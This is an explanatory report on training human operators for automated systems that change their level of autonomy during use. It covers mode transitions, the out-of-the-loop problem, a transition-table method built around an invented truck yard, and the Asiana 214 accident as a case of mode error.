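# Training human operators for systems whose level of autonomy changes during use

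## Why changing levels of autonomy call for different training

Some automated systems change how much they do on their own while people are using them. A car steers itself along a motorway and then hands the steering back to the driver. A search robot drives itself towards a point on a map until its operator takes over with a joystick. An emergency system in a light aircraft flies and lands the plane when the pilot stops responding. Anyone who works with such a system has to learn its functions, as with any automation, and also keep track of which tasks are theirs as the division of work changes.

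A *mode* is a state of the system that determines which tasks the system does, which the operator does, and how the system responds to the operator's inputs. The *level of autonomy* is how much of a task the system decides and carries out without the operator. A *transition* is any change from one mode to another, whoever or whatever starts it. Two modes can have similar levels of autonomy but leave the operator with different work. For example, cruise control handles speed and lane keeping handles steering, so they have roughly the same level but leave the driver with different tasks. A single machine can also have different levels for different functions. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) treats the level as a choice for each function and notes that the level for a given task can change over time.

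### Who may change the level

The training operators need depends a good deal on who has the authority to start a transition. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, distinguishes static, adaptable and adaptive automation. Under static automation, the division of tasks is fixed. The review puts the ordinary autopilot in this category, even though the pilot can turn it on and off. With adaptable automation, the operator chooses when the level changes. With adaptive automation, the system chooses, based on the situation or an estimate of the operator's state. The line between static and adaptable automation is thin, because a pilot who switches the autopilot on and off throughout a flight is redividing the work by hand. For a trainer, it is more useful to ask whether the operator has to decide when to change the level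 in the middle of the task, while doing other things.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built an adaptable system with a small robot that searched the offices of a university building. From a laptop, the operator could either drive the robot manually using its camera view or click a point on a map and let the robot navigate there on its own. In this version, only the operator could switch between the two modes.

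Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as those that change their behaviour to meet their users' changing needs, often without explicit instructions. Such systems need something to trigger each change. In the usual design, sensors track signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the phase of flight, and a model uses them to estimate workload or fatigue. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the software takes over a task or gives one back. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, sets out this design step by step. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a research system of this kind that uses the controllers' brain activity as the signal. Estimating workload or fatigue from such signals is still hard. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues judged it technically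 infeasible for their own simulator and instead calculated workload from the known mix of tasks on the screen. Operators today are probably more likely to meet cruder triggers, such as a sensor limit or a pilot who has stopped touching the controls.

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, has triggers like these. It also uses mixed control, in which either the person or the system may start a change. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* explains that Autoland can start itself or a person can start it, and that it then takes full control, finds an airport and lands. That person need not be a pilot, as *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports activation buttons throughout the cabin of one newly certified model. More than 15 aircraft models now carry the system, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026).

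### What ordinary automation training covers

Ordinary automation training assumes a fairly fixed division of work. Trainees learn what each function does, how to use it normally, how it fails, and how to return to manual control when it does (manual reversion). Much of the thinking behind this comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a brief paper on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge matched the training equipment to the skill. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to recognize faults that show in a steady display. Faults that show as a change over time need a dynamic simulator, and fast, accurate reactions need a high-fidelity one. To maintain manual skill, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible.

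She also argued that written instructions cannot cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies.

### Bainbridge's argument and the operator out of the loop

These suggestions are part of a larger argument that automation can increase the need for training. Bainbridge writes that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and both tasks are harder than they look.

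Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. Operators take over when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual even though theirs has declined.

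Diagnosing problems requires knowledge of the process. People retrieve this knowledge well only if they use it often, and they learn little of it from classroom theory without practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who has to step in quickly must act on very little information.

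Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training, and called this "perhaps the final irony". She was reasoning from other people's studies of skill, memory and attention, and did not compare training programmes.

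Researchers now call the combined result the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes operators who turn from active controllers into passive supervisors of machines that very rarely fail, and become worse at predicting what the machine will do. In the short run, they lose situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what matters in the surroundings, understand it and foresee how it will develop. Endsley traces the loss to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, changes in the information that reaches the operator, and the difference between processing information actively and merely receiving it. As a result, operators are slow to detect a problem and then slow to regain their understanding of the situation. Her "automation conundrum", which is close to Bainbridge's last irony, is that the more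 automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must take control.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* points to another proposed cause, the operator's fading sense of controlling events. How much each cause contributes remains uncertain, and *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes the problem as still difficult to quantify after decades of research.

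Operators can restore lost skill by practicing before a shift, but they have to rebuild lost awareness at every takeover because it depends on where the particular vehicle is and what is in front of it. Training can at most teach them a quick way to do this.

Changing the level of autonomy during use is partly meant to keep the operator in practice and informed, because the system can hand tasks back in quiet periods. But each handback can also cause problems. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that a change of control rearranges the operator's attention and awareness, often when performance is most fragile, and that the effects depend partly on whether the operator agreed to the change.

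### What a moving division of work adds

When the division of work is fixed, an operator can learn it once. When it moves, the operator has to know at each moment who holds each task. Bainbridge touched on this in a late passage on computer aids that take over decisions when the operator is busy: people must know which tasks the computer is dealing with and how, or they will have the troubles of a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. (A person who is wrong about the mode can do the right thing for the wrong one, which is called a mode error.)

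Colleagues elsewhere can also be wrong about who is able to act. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland started itself in its first real emergency. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it on, and the aircraft landed safely. The automatic message to air traffic control mentioned crew incapacitation, which caused confusion on the ground about whether the pilots were unconscious, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*. The aircraft's operating company later said that they had been conscious throughout and ready to fly by hand.

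Operators also need to know who can change the level of autonomy and what makes the software change it. In the second version of their robot, Chiou and colleagues let the software switch levels too, whenever progress fell too far behind that of an expert planner. Some of the twelve volunteers drove up to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected a drop in performance and switched to autonomy, and the volunteers switched back. Level changes rose from about 9 a run when only the operator could switch to about 15 when both could. The software started only 3.4 of those, so the volunteers were also switching more often, in part probably to undo the software's changes. They generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive. Average times were somewhat longer when both could switch, though with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Operators who knew what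 triggered the software's switches could at least have anticipated them.

Operators also have to adjust how much they rely on the system when its mode changes. Endsley describes well-calibrated trust as situational. It depends on whether the system is working, is getting good data, is within the conditions its programmers planned for, and will act in ways that serve the operator's goals. These factors can differ between modes, or change within the same mode from one hour to the next.

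*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) gives slight evidence that novices do not work out for themselves how much to use autonomy. Twenty people drove a simulated robot through five identical search runs, ten of them with mixed control. By the fifth run, the mixed-control group left the robot in autonomy 77% of the time. An experimenter with long practice used autonomy for 59% of his run and finished in 272 seconds, about ten seconds sooner. One run by one expert cannot establish the right proportion, but it suggests that the novices had not found it.

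A level of autonomy describes how tasks are divided before and after a change of mode, but not during the handover, when one party is letting go of a task and the other has not quite taken it up. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports a broader criticism, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome at all. Operators still need to know what they are responsible for during those seconds, both in practice and in law.

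Training in researchers' own experiments covers these matters unevenly. The 2023 robot course lasted 20 to 25 minutes and covered the screen, manual driving, the robot's size and movement, the autonomous mode and the things that could degrade performance. It ended with practice in switching and an obstacle course that everyone had to pass. This training was more careful than most, but the trainees were still getting faster after five runs and about an hour and a quarter. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a simulator in which software recommends taking over altitude and heading and the pilot accepts or refuses. It describes ten minutes of practice with the aircraft's controls and ten with the mission's documents and tasks, but mentions no practice in judging a recommendation. Neither experiment used an operational course, so they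 are weak evidence of what employers teach.

More training is not always the answer. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to their own field, including its reliance on training and other standard remedies. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger. Training operators to cope with a badly signalled transition could have this effect, because it gives designers less reason to signal the transition properly.

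### An invented example: the truck yard

Later sections also use the following invented example. A freight yard runs six slow automated trucks that move trailers between a gate and a row of loading docks. One operator looks after all six from a remote desk with camera views, a wheel and pedals. Each truck has four driving modes.

| Mode | What the truck does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
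| Remote manual driving | Carries out steering, brake and accelerator commands | Drives, and watches for obstacles |
| Assisted driving | Limits speed and brakes for obstacles it detects | Steers, chooses the speed and watches for what the truck may miss |
| Supervised autonomy | Plans and drives the route | Watches, and can veto a manoeuvre |
| Independent autonomy | Plans and drives the route, and calls for help when it cannot continue | Attends to other trucks until a call comes |

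From any of the four, the operator or the truck can bring about a safe stop, in which the truck stands still with its brakes on (generally called a *minimal risk condition*). The operator can select any driving mode, and the truck can request help and stops if nobody answers, so control in the yard is mixed. The operator at the desk also does two jobs, as a *remote driver* who steers, brakes or accelerates the truck from a distance and as a *remote assistant* who only advises a truck that is driving itself.

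Suppose truck 3, in independent autonomy, meets a fallen pallet and calls the operator. The operator, who is driving truck 5 manually, stops it and switches truck 3 to assisted driving to steer around the pallet. Ordinary training would have covered the call tone, the steering wheel and the cameras, but the operator also has to know whether truck 3 still brakes for pedestrians while its camera picture loads, and whether truck 5 is in a safe stop or only stationary in manual mode while the operator looks at another screen.

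## Working out what operators must be trained to do

A *training needs analysis* compares what a job demands with what the trainees can already do, and the course then teaches the difference. For a system that changes its level of autonomy, the analyst has to examine the transitions between modes as well as the modes themselves. A list of the yard truck's functions would miss the question about truck 3's brakes, because that question concerns the few seconds between one mode and the next.

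Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no "I" in HAT*, set out a seven-step analysis for teams of people and software agents, derived from research on human teams. The analyst first describes all the team's tasks, divides them between person and machine, and lists what each must do to help the other. In step four, the analyst identifies the tasks that depend on one another and decides on the style of interaction, including who may redivide the work. In the remaining steps, the analyst picks out the critical tasks, works out the knowledge and skills they require, and links these back to the team's goals. For a machine with four modes, a single decision about interaction style isn't detailed enough, because the operator's difficulties differ from one transition to another. A table with a row for each transition provides the detail needed in step four.

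### Listing the modes and the transitions

The analyst starts by identifying the modes from the machine's behaviour rather than the labels on its screen. If an obstacle sensor failed and the truck carried on in assisted driving, it would in effect be in a new mode, because only the operator could brake for obstacles. The yard's trucks stop when that sensor fails, so operators don't have to learn a fifth driving mode.

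Operators must also be trained in the transitions between modes. Going from assisted to manual driving differs from going back, so each direction counts separately, and *n* modes give *n*(*n* − 1) transitions. The yard's four driving modes give 12. Counting the safe stop as a fifth state adds four ways into the stop and four ways out, for a total of 20. Extra modes therefore add a lot to teach, because the number of transitions grows roughly with the square of the number of modes.

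The analyst then marks each pair as routine, rare but dangerous, or forbidden. For the yard, the result might look like this.

| From | To | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote manual | Assisted | Routine | The truck starts limiting speed and braking for obstacles while the operator goes on steering |
| Remote manual | Supervised | Routine | From a standstill, the truck takes over steering and speed while the operator watches |
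| Remote manual | Independent | Forbidden | The truck has not yet shown, under supervision, that it knows where it is |
| Assisted | Remote manual | Rare but dangerous | Obstacle braking ends, although the steering feels the same |
| Assisted | Supervised | Routine | The truck resumes its route after the operator has steered round something |
| Assisted | Independent | Forbidden | The truck has not yet shown, under supervision, that it knows where it is |
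| Supervised | Remote manual | Forbidden | The operator would receive the steering and lose obstacle braking at the same moment |
| Supervised | Assisted | Rare but dangerous | The operator takes the wheel of a moving truck, usually because something is going wrong |
| Supervised | Independent | Routine | The operator stops watching |
| Independent | Remote manual | Forbidden | The operator would have to drive, without obstacle braking, a truck that nobody has been watching |
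| Independent | Supervised | Routine | The operator starts watching, often after a call |
| Independent | Assisted | Rare but dangerous | The operator takes the steering of a truck that nobody has been watching |

The operator can still switch from any mode to any other, but four of these changes require going through a third mode. A change should be marked "forbidden" only if the software refuses the command. If only a yard rule prohibits it, an operator in a hurry can break the rule, so the row belongs with the dangerous ones. Trainees should also try the blocked commands, because a command with no visible effect is easy to mistake for a fault.

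The law sometimes forbids a transition. DGITM (2024), the French government's transport infrastructure directorate, quotes European regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, which bars a "remote intervention operator" from driving the vehicle and requires the automated system to keep driving throughout. If that rule applied to the yard, remote manual and assisted driving would both be ruled out, leaving two of the 12 pairs. The operators would need a much shorter course, with no driving practice.

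### Filling in the rows

For each permitted transition, the analyst records who may start it, what triggers it, what warning the operator gets, how much time there is, which tasks transfer, what information the receiver needs, and what happens if nobody responds. Here are three of the yard's rows in full (all times and distances in the example are invented).

| | Independent to assisted | Assisted to remote manual | Supervised to independent |
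|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | The operator, usually after a call from the truck | The operator | The operator, though the truck may refuse |
| Trigger | An obstacle the truck cannot pass | Repeated braking for something harmless, such as loose plastic sheeting | A clear route, and other trucks that need attention |
| Warning | A tone and a flashing tile as the truck slows down | A confirmation box | A message that the truck has accepted or refused |
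| Time available | 20 seconds until the truck stops | No limit, as the truck is standing still | No limit |
| Tasks that change hands | Steering and choice of speed pass to the operator | Speed limiting and obstacle braking pass to the operator | The operator gives up watching and vetoing |
| Information the receiver needs | A live camera picture, the position of the obstacle, and whether obstacle braking is on | Every camera view, and the knowledge that the truck will no longer brake by itself | For the truck, its own position and working sensors |
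| If nobody responds | The truck makes a safe stop | The truck stays where it is, in assisted driving | The truck stays in supervised autonomy, unwatched if the operator has turned away |

The triggers are the hardest entries to complete without asking people who work at the site. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* reports 105 scenarios in which an automated vehicle might need remote help, drawn from interviews with 13 safety experts at one site, the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham. A yard is simpler than an exhibition centre, but its gate staff and drivers probably know of dozens of situations that the truck's manufacturer has never heard of.

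To fill in the information row, an analyst can borrow from core task analysis, which *Analyzing the remote operation task to support highly automated vehicles* applies to remote operation on open roads. The analyst starts with the demands the environment places on the operator, then works out the skills and knowledge needed to meet them. In the yard, a reversing lorry places different demands on the operator from a fallen pallet, even when both produce the same call tone.

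The time entry should allow for network delay. In an interview for the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility, Sauvain discusses a report by the Swiss roads office on how much of this delay a remote driver can manage. If the call takes a second to reach the desk and the steering command takes another second to get back, the operator in the yard has only 18 of the specified 20 seconds.

I would be wrong to treat every late response as equally serious, so the last row of the table deserves early attention.

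A safe stop in an open lane delays work in the yard, but one across the gate road could cause a collision if lorries are turning in behind.

### Turning rows into learning objectives

A learning objective needs a condition, an action and a standard. "Understands the handover from independent autonomy" has none of these, so an examiner could not mark it. The three rows above give objectives like the following.

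- *Independent to assisted.* While the operator is driving truck 5 manually, truck 3 calls from independent autonomy (condition). The operator puts truck 5 into a safe stop, waits for truck 3's live picture, states whether its obstacle braking is on, and takes the steering (action). The operator does this within 18 seconds or lets truck 3 stop, and never steers before the picture is live, in 20 varied runs out of 20 (standard).
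- *Assisted to remote manual.* A truck has stopped for plastic sheeting, and a pedestrian shows in one side camera only (condition). The operator checks every view, waits for the pedestrian to leave, changes mode, drives past the sheeting and selects assisted driving again (action). The truck never moves with a person within ten metres, and is back in assisted driving within one truck length of the sheeting, in every run (standard).
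- *Supervised to independent.* Three other trucks are active, and the truck refuses the change in five runs out of 20, in an order the trainee cannot predict (condition). The operator selects independent autonomy and reads the reply before looking away (action). The operator never leaves a truck that has refused (standard).

The standards come from the table, so they depend on what the truck and the yard require, not on what an average trainee manages. The third objective covers a routine change. Operators make it many times a shift and will soon stop reading the reply, so the test has to include the refusals. In ordinary work, though, they get little practice at the two dangerous changes.

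### What published lists of skills add

The table helps an analyst find procedures and facts, but it can miss general abilities and attitudes. Several groups have published lists of the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to work with automated machines, and the analyst can check the table against them.

Rebensky and colleagues drew their list from the research literature and arranged it along two scales: how much responsibility the machine has, and how complex the team and its task are. In any team, people need to understand the machine's capabilities and everyone's roles. As the machine takes on more or riskier work, the list adds adaptability, calibrated trust and the ability to manage a team. As complexity grows, for example through distance or a larger number of machines, it adds skill in monitoring performance. The placement is loose, though, since the paper's text ties monitoring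 to more autonomous machines while its table lists the skill under complexity. An operator with six trucks needs it for both reasons, and also needs to know when to stop checking one truck, because that takes time away from the other five.

*Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) reviews research and the human factors behind past mishaps for the US Navy. Its nine items, grouped under communication, trust and workload, range from applying rules and troubleshooting to trust in automation. The requirement that pilots be able to recognize how their workload changes before, during and after using each mode is especially relevant to changing autonomy. A transition table that lists tasks but not workload would miss this.

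Operators may need to be recruited for some attributes rather than trained in them. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, mark each attribute on their list as something to train, to select for, or both. They would train people in role clarity and in a shared understanding of who does what, and select for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. They mark adaptability and a general willingness to trust as both. They present the list as a hypothesis for others to test, and parts of it look doubtful for this kind of work. For instance, they suggest that agreeable people may accept a machine's decisions without fully understanding them, which in a yard operator could amount to over-reliance.

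Researchers on autonomous ships have consulted practitioners more extensively. In *The human element in autonomous shipping*, Belabyad, Kontovas and colleagues (2025) had 174 experts rate eleven groups of skills against four criteria. They then ranked the groups by how close each came to a hypothetical best case and how far it was from a hypothetical worst case. Operational skills, digital skills and maritime competency ranked highest. They also describe an earlier expert ranking by Ceylani and colleagues, which put reasoning, decision-making and other cognitive skills first. The two studies gave their experts different categories, which may explain part of the difference.

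Skill lists agree more when their headings are broad, but headings that broad would fit many skilled jobs, so the agreement gives a course designer little help. *Skills and competencies for operating maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS)* (Belabyad, Kontovas and colleagues, 2025) derives four groups from 67 studies: technical and digital skills, operational and managerial skills, higher-order thinking, and interpersonal skills. Most items on the military lists would fit somewhere in these groups. For small drones, *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists workload management and crew coordination alongside technical expertise. The military lists are also not independent, since Rebensky and colleagues draw heavily on Dubrow and Orvis.

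Studies disagree about how much traditional seafaring skill remote operators need. According to the ranking study by Belabyad and colleagues, one review predicts that skill with the magnetic compass and manual position-fixing will become redundant, while two other studies recommend that remote operators first earn a traditional seafaring qualification. For a yard, the equivalent question is whether a remote operator should first learn to drive a truck from its cab. The transition table partly answers this. The operator needs driving skill as long as the two modes with a steering wheel remain, although some of that skill may be specific to driving from the desk.

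Analysts can also start from existing jobs. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) used a literature review and interviews to work out a remote operator's duties from those of the safety driver and test assistant who ride in trial vehicles. This gives a solid starting list, but people in the vehicle can feel it brake and look out of the window, so an analyst still has to extend the list to cover what a remote operator cannot sense directly.

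*CMOROC / Project Summary* (2023), from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), describes a process analysis on board a feeder ship, a ferry and a bulk carrier, which led to four kinds of task for a remote centre: direct control, monitoring, emergencies and planning. EMSA combined the observations with interviews and workshops. The resulting minimum competence tables apply whether or not the ship has a crew on board, which fits poorly with the idea that each level of autonomy needs its own list of skills. The minimum can be the same with and without a crew while the full requirement differs, but the case for different lists rests mainly on reasoning and expert judgement. Studies that train people on different lists and compare their performance would be stronger evidence.

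### Choosing between training and redesign

A thorough analysis will find some poorly designed transitions. The easy response is to add more training. Anania and colleagues come close to accepting this when they anticipate "training being the opportunity to correct for any limitations in design". Their reason is practical, since armed forces often buy unmanned systems quickly, before anyone fully understands how crews will use them. They also want designers and trainers to work together from early on.

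The objection is that training is a poor way to deal with a design fault. A manufacturer can correct a fault in the truck once, whereas the yard has to teach every new operator to work around it and then keep them in practice. Operators may still forget the workaround when they are tired or busy, and an investigator may then blame them. A design change can also help people without extra training. Dubrow and Orvis cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which messages about what a car was doing made driving worse, while messages about why made it better.

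A workable test is whether trained operators can take over within the time available even on the slowest run. Suppose trained operators take over truck 3 in 11 seconds on average, but the slowest run takes 26. The transition fails because the slowest run exceeds the 18 seconds available, even though the average is well within the limit. If a late takeover would only leave the truck stopped in an open lane, the yard may decide to accept the delay. If it would leave the truck stopped across the gate road, the manufacturer should make the truck stop before the road and call the operator from there, which removes the deadline.

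The change from supervised to assisted driving fails more clearly. A truck at 10 km/h covers six metres in just over two seconds. If it turns towards a person that far away, the operator has to notice, decide and steer in that time, over a network. Some operators will manage this in a simulator, but nobody should rely on it, so in that mode the truck needs to brake for people by itself and the operator needs a stop button.

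Operators can also make mistakes in transitions that have no deadline. The change from assisted to remote manual driving has none, but sooner or later an operator will pass the plastic sheeting and forget to switch obstacle braking back on. It would be better to design the truck to return to assisted driving automatically after ten metres. However, this would create a transition that the truck starts by itself, so the analyst would have to add a new row and operators would have to learn it.

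An employer who has already bought the trucks may be unable to change them, but the last step of the analysis by Rebensky and colleagues allows for restructuring people's roles as well as training or selecting them. In the yard, that could mean fewer trucks per operator, a lower speed limit near the gate, or a second person at the desk during busy hours.

Some uncertainty remains under any design, as defenders of training can point out. No list of triggers is complete, and no number of trials can prove that operators will succeed every time. If operators succeed in all 60 of 60 independent practice runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of runs). Real calls may also be harder than the practice ones. Passing the test therefore never shows that a transition is safe, although failing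 it can show that the transition needs redesign. Bainbridge's advice on unknown faults still applies to the uncertainty that remains, and the yard's operators should practise a general response to calls that fit none of the rows. They should stop the truck, find out what is around it, and only then choose a mode.

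## Teaching which mode the system is in and what it will do next

An operator can know the whole transition table and still be wrong about which mode a truck is in. If the operator looks away during remote manual driving, as is normal during independent autonomy, nobody is watching for obstacles while the truck moves. Operators therefore have to learn what each mode does, how to tell which one is active, and how to predict what will happen next.

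### Mode errors and mode awareness

Early research on mode errors (actions that suit the mode a person believes is active but not the actual one) dealt mostly with word processors and similar devices, which change mode only when the user does something. Problems on these devices arise only when the user acts, and the user usually sees the result at once.

In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that this account was too simple for airliners. A flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode without a command from the pilot. It may do so because the aircraft has reached a programmed altitude, or to keep it out of an unsafe condition. Pilots can then make a mistake by not acting, because they don't know they need to. The effects may take minutes to show.

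Operators need *mode awareness*, which means knowing the current mode and what the system will do next as a result. Predicting mode changes also helps them keep track of the current mode. Pilots can't watch the mode display for a whole flight, so they have to predict when a change is due and check the display then.

An operator can command a mode change without meaning to. Sarter and Woods describe the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990, in which the pilot put the aircraft into open descent mode without realizing it and the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by descending. One of the three ways to enter the mode was indirect. It engaged if the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. A pilot who didn't know how close the aircraft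 was to that altitude had no reason to expect a mode change or check for one.

To see how common such gaps were, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events chosen to test their understanding of the automation. In one event, an aborted takeoff, the pilots had to disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, to get full manual control. Thirteen of the 20 did not know that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Three more could describe the active modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it, which Sarter and Woods call *inert knowledge*. Only four responded correctly, and one of them said he was just following standard procedure.

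The pilots were no better at predicting what the system would do next. Only one could give the full sequence of mode indications for the takeoff, and five knew when the go-around mode (for abandoning a landing) would become available. Fourteen of the pilots had flown this kind of cockpit in service, and six were just finishing their training for it. Experience clearly helped with some routine steps. Five of the six newcomers at least once entered a new target and forgot to activate a mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only a few of the tasks, and the experienced pilots also had trouble with the rare events.

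Sarter and Woods attribute the problems to faulty mental models and to displays that don't show clearly what the automation is doing. Each of these causes makes the other worse. If the display doesn't show what the automation did, operators can't tell that their prediction was wrong, and they can hold a mistaken belief through years of uneventful work.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. The weather was good, and no fault in the aircraft explained the crash. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), gives the sequence of modes.

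The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

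At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but it was slowing down and its engines were still at idle. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so.

The pilot misunderstood what the autothrottle would do after he moved the levers. In *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), NTSB investigator William Bramble explains that the pilot expected it to resume controlling the speed. The pilot also counted on a feature called wake-up, which applies thrust when the aircraft gets too slow but does not work in HOLD. This exception is easy to miss because wake-up does work when the autothrottle is further from being in use than it is in HOLD.

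| State of the autothrottle | Is it controlling airspeed? | Will it add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected and in speed mode | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnected, with wake-up available | No | Yes |
| Connected, in HOLD | No | No |

The pilot told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). This is true of its low-speed protection in the first two rows of the table.

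His belief also affected where he looked. Bramble points out that people's expectations guide their gaze, and the crew expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. The supervising pilot took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. A wrong mental model can therefore persist because it draws attention away from the instrument that would correct it.

Accounts conflict on what the pilot had learned in training. UPI reports that two pilots from his class told investigators an instructor had warned them that the autothrottle would not re-engage by itself after going into HOLD, and had said that this had happened to him. Yet according to Informa Markets, an events and publishing company, neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned the exception. Both accounts may be roughly true if one instructor gave the warning in his classes but it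 was never part of the written course. Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator, said at the conference where Bramble spoke that the airline had not changed its manuals or asked Boeing about the matter.

An instructor had also shown the pilot wake-up working in the simulator. The pilot told investigators that he was "astonished" that the aircraft would do this. He had at most heard about the case in which the protection fails, so it isn't surprising that he remembered the demonstration.

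Other pilots had the same gap in their knowledge. According to NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the aviation news site FlightGlobal, a test pilot for the US aviation regulator had flown the Boeing 787's similar system and had not understood the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that crews widely knew of it. One student's lack of study is a weak explanation for such a common misunderstanding, although the pilot himself said he felt he should have studied more.

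The NTSB listed the complexity of the automation among the contributing factors, along with its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. It saw a need for a simpler design and better teaching of the system. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that Boeing disputed the role of complexity. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the airline, asked for stricter use of callouts when pilots change a mode, supervision of new instructors, guidance on two switches that affect the autothrottle, and more manual flying. Callouts bear most directly on mode awareness. The pilot did not announce that he had selected flight level change, and his supervisor, probably busy with the flaps, did not see it.

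The two switches control the flight directors, displays that guide the pilot's steering. If both had been off at once, the autothrottle would have gone into speed mode and held 137 knots. The crew turned each one off, but the two were never off together. Few people would guess that a display switch can affect whether the engines hold the speed, so operators have to learn such links explicitly or the designer has to remove them.

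Better mode knowledge was one of several things that could have prevented the accident. The NTSB thought that a pilot with more practice flying the 777 by hand would most likely have recognized the falling speed and added power. Fatigue and a badly planned descent also contributed, so the accident isn't proof that better teaching about HOLD would have been enough.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's simplified model

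No operator can remember the machine's full logic, so every mental model is a simplification, and a trainer needs to know which simplifications are safe. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for checking this by comparing the machine's state diagram with the operator's simpler one.

The analyst first diagrams the machine's states and the events that move it between them, which may be commands or conditions the machine detects. A second diagram shows what the operator believes, usually with fewer states. The analyst must also sort the machine's states into groups that the operator needs to tell apart to do the task. If the operator needs to know only whether a truck will brake for people, there are two groups, however many modes the truck has.

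The analyst then runs both diagrams side by side, with the same starting point and events, and looks for mismatches. The most dangerous mismatch occurs when the operator's diagram reaches one group while the machine is in another. If the machine can make a change that is missing from the operator's diagram, the change will surprise the operator. If the operator's diagram contains a change that the machine can't make, the operator will press a button and nothing will happen.

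The basic condition is short enough to write down. Let *f*(*m*) be the state in the operator's model that stands for machine state *m*, and *c*(*m*) the group to which *m* belongs for the task. For any two machine states *m*₁ and *m*₂:

*if f*(*m*₁) = *f*(*m*₂), *then c*(*m*₁) = *c*(*m*₂)

The operator may treat two machine states as one only if the difference between them doesn't matter to the task and the same event would not take them into states that the operator must tell apart. HOLD fails the second condition. While the speed was right, it made no practical difference whether the autothrottle was in HOLD or in speed mode, but once the speed fell too low, speed mode would have added thrust and HOLD did not.

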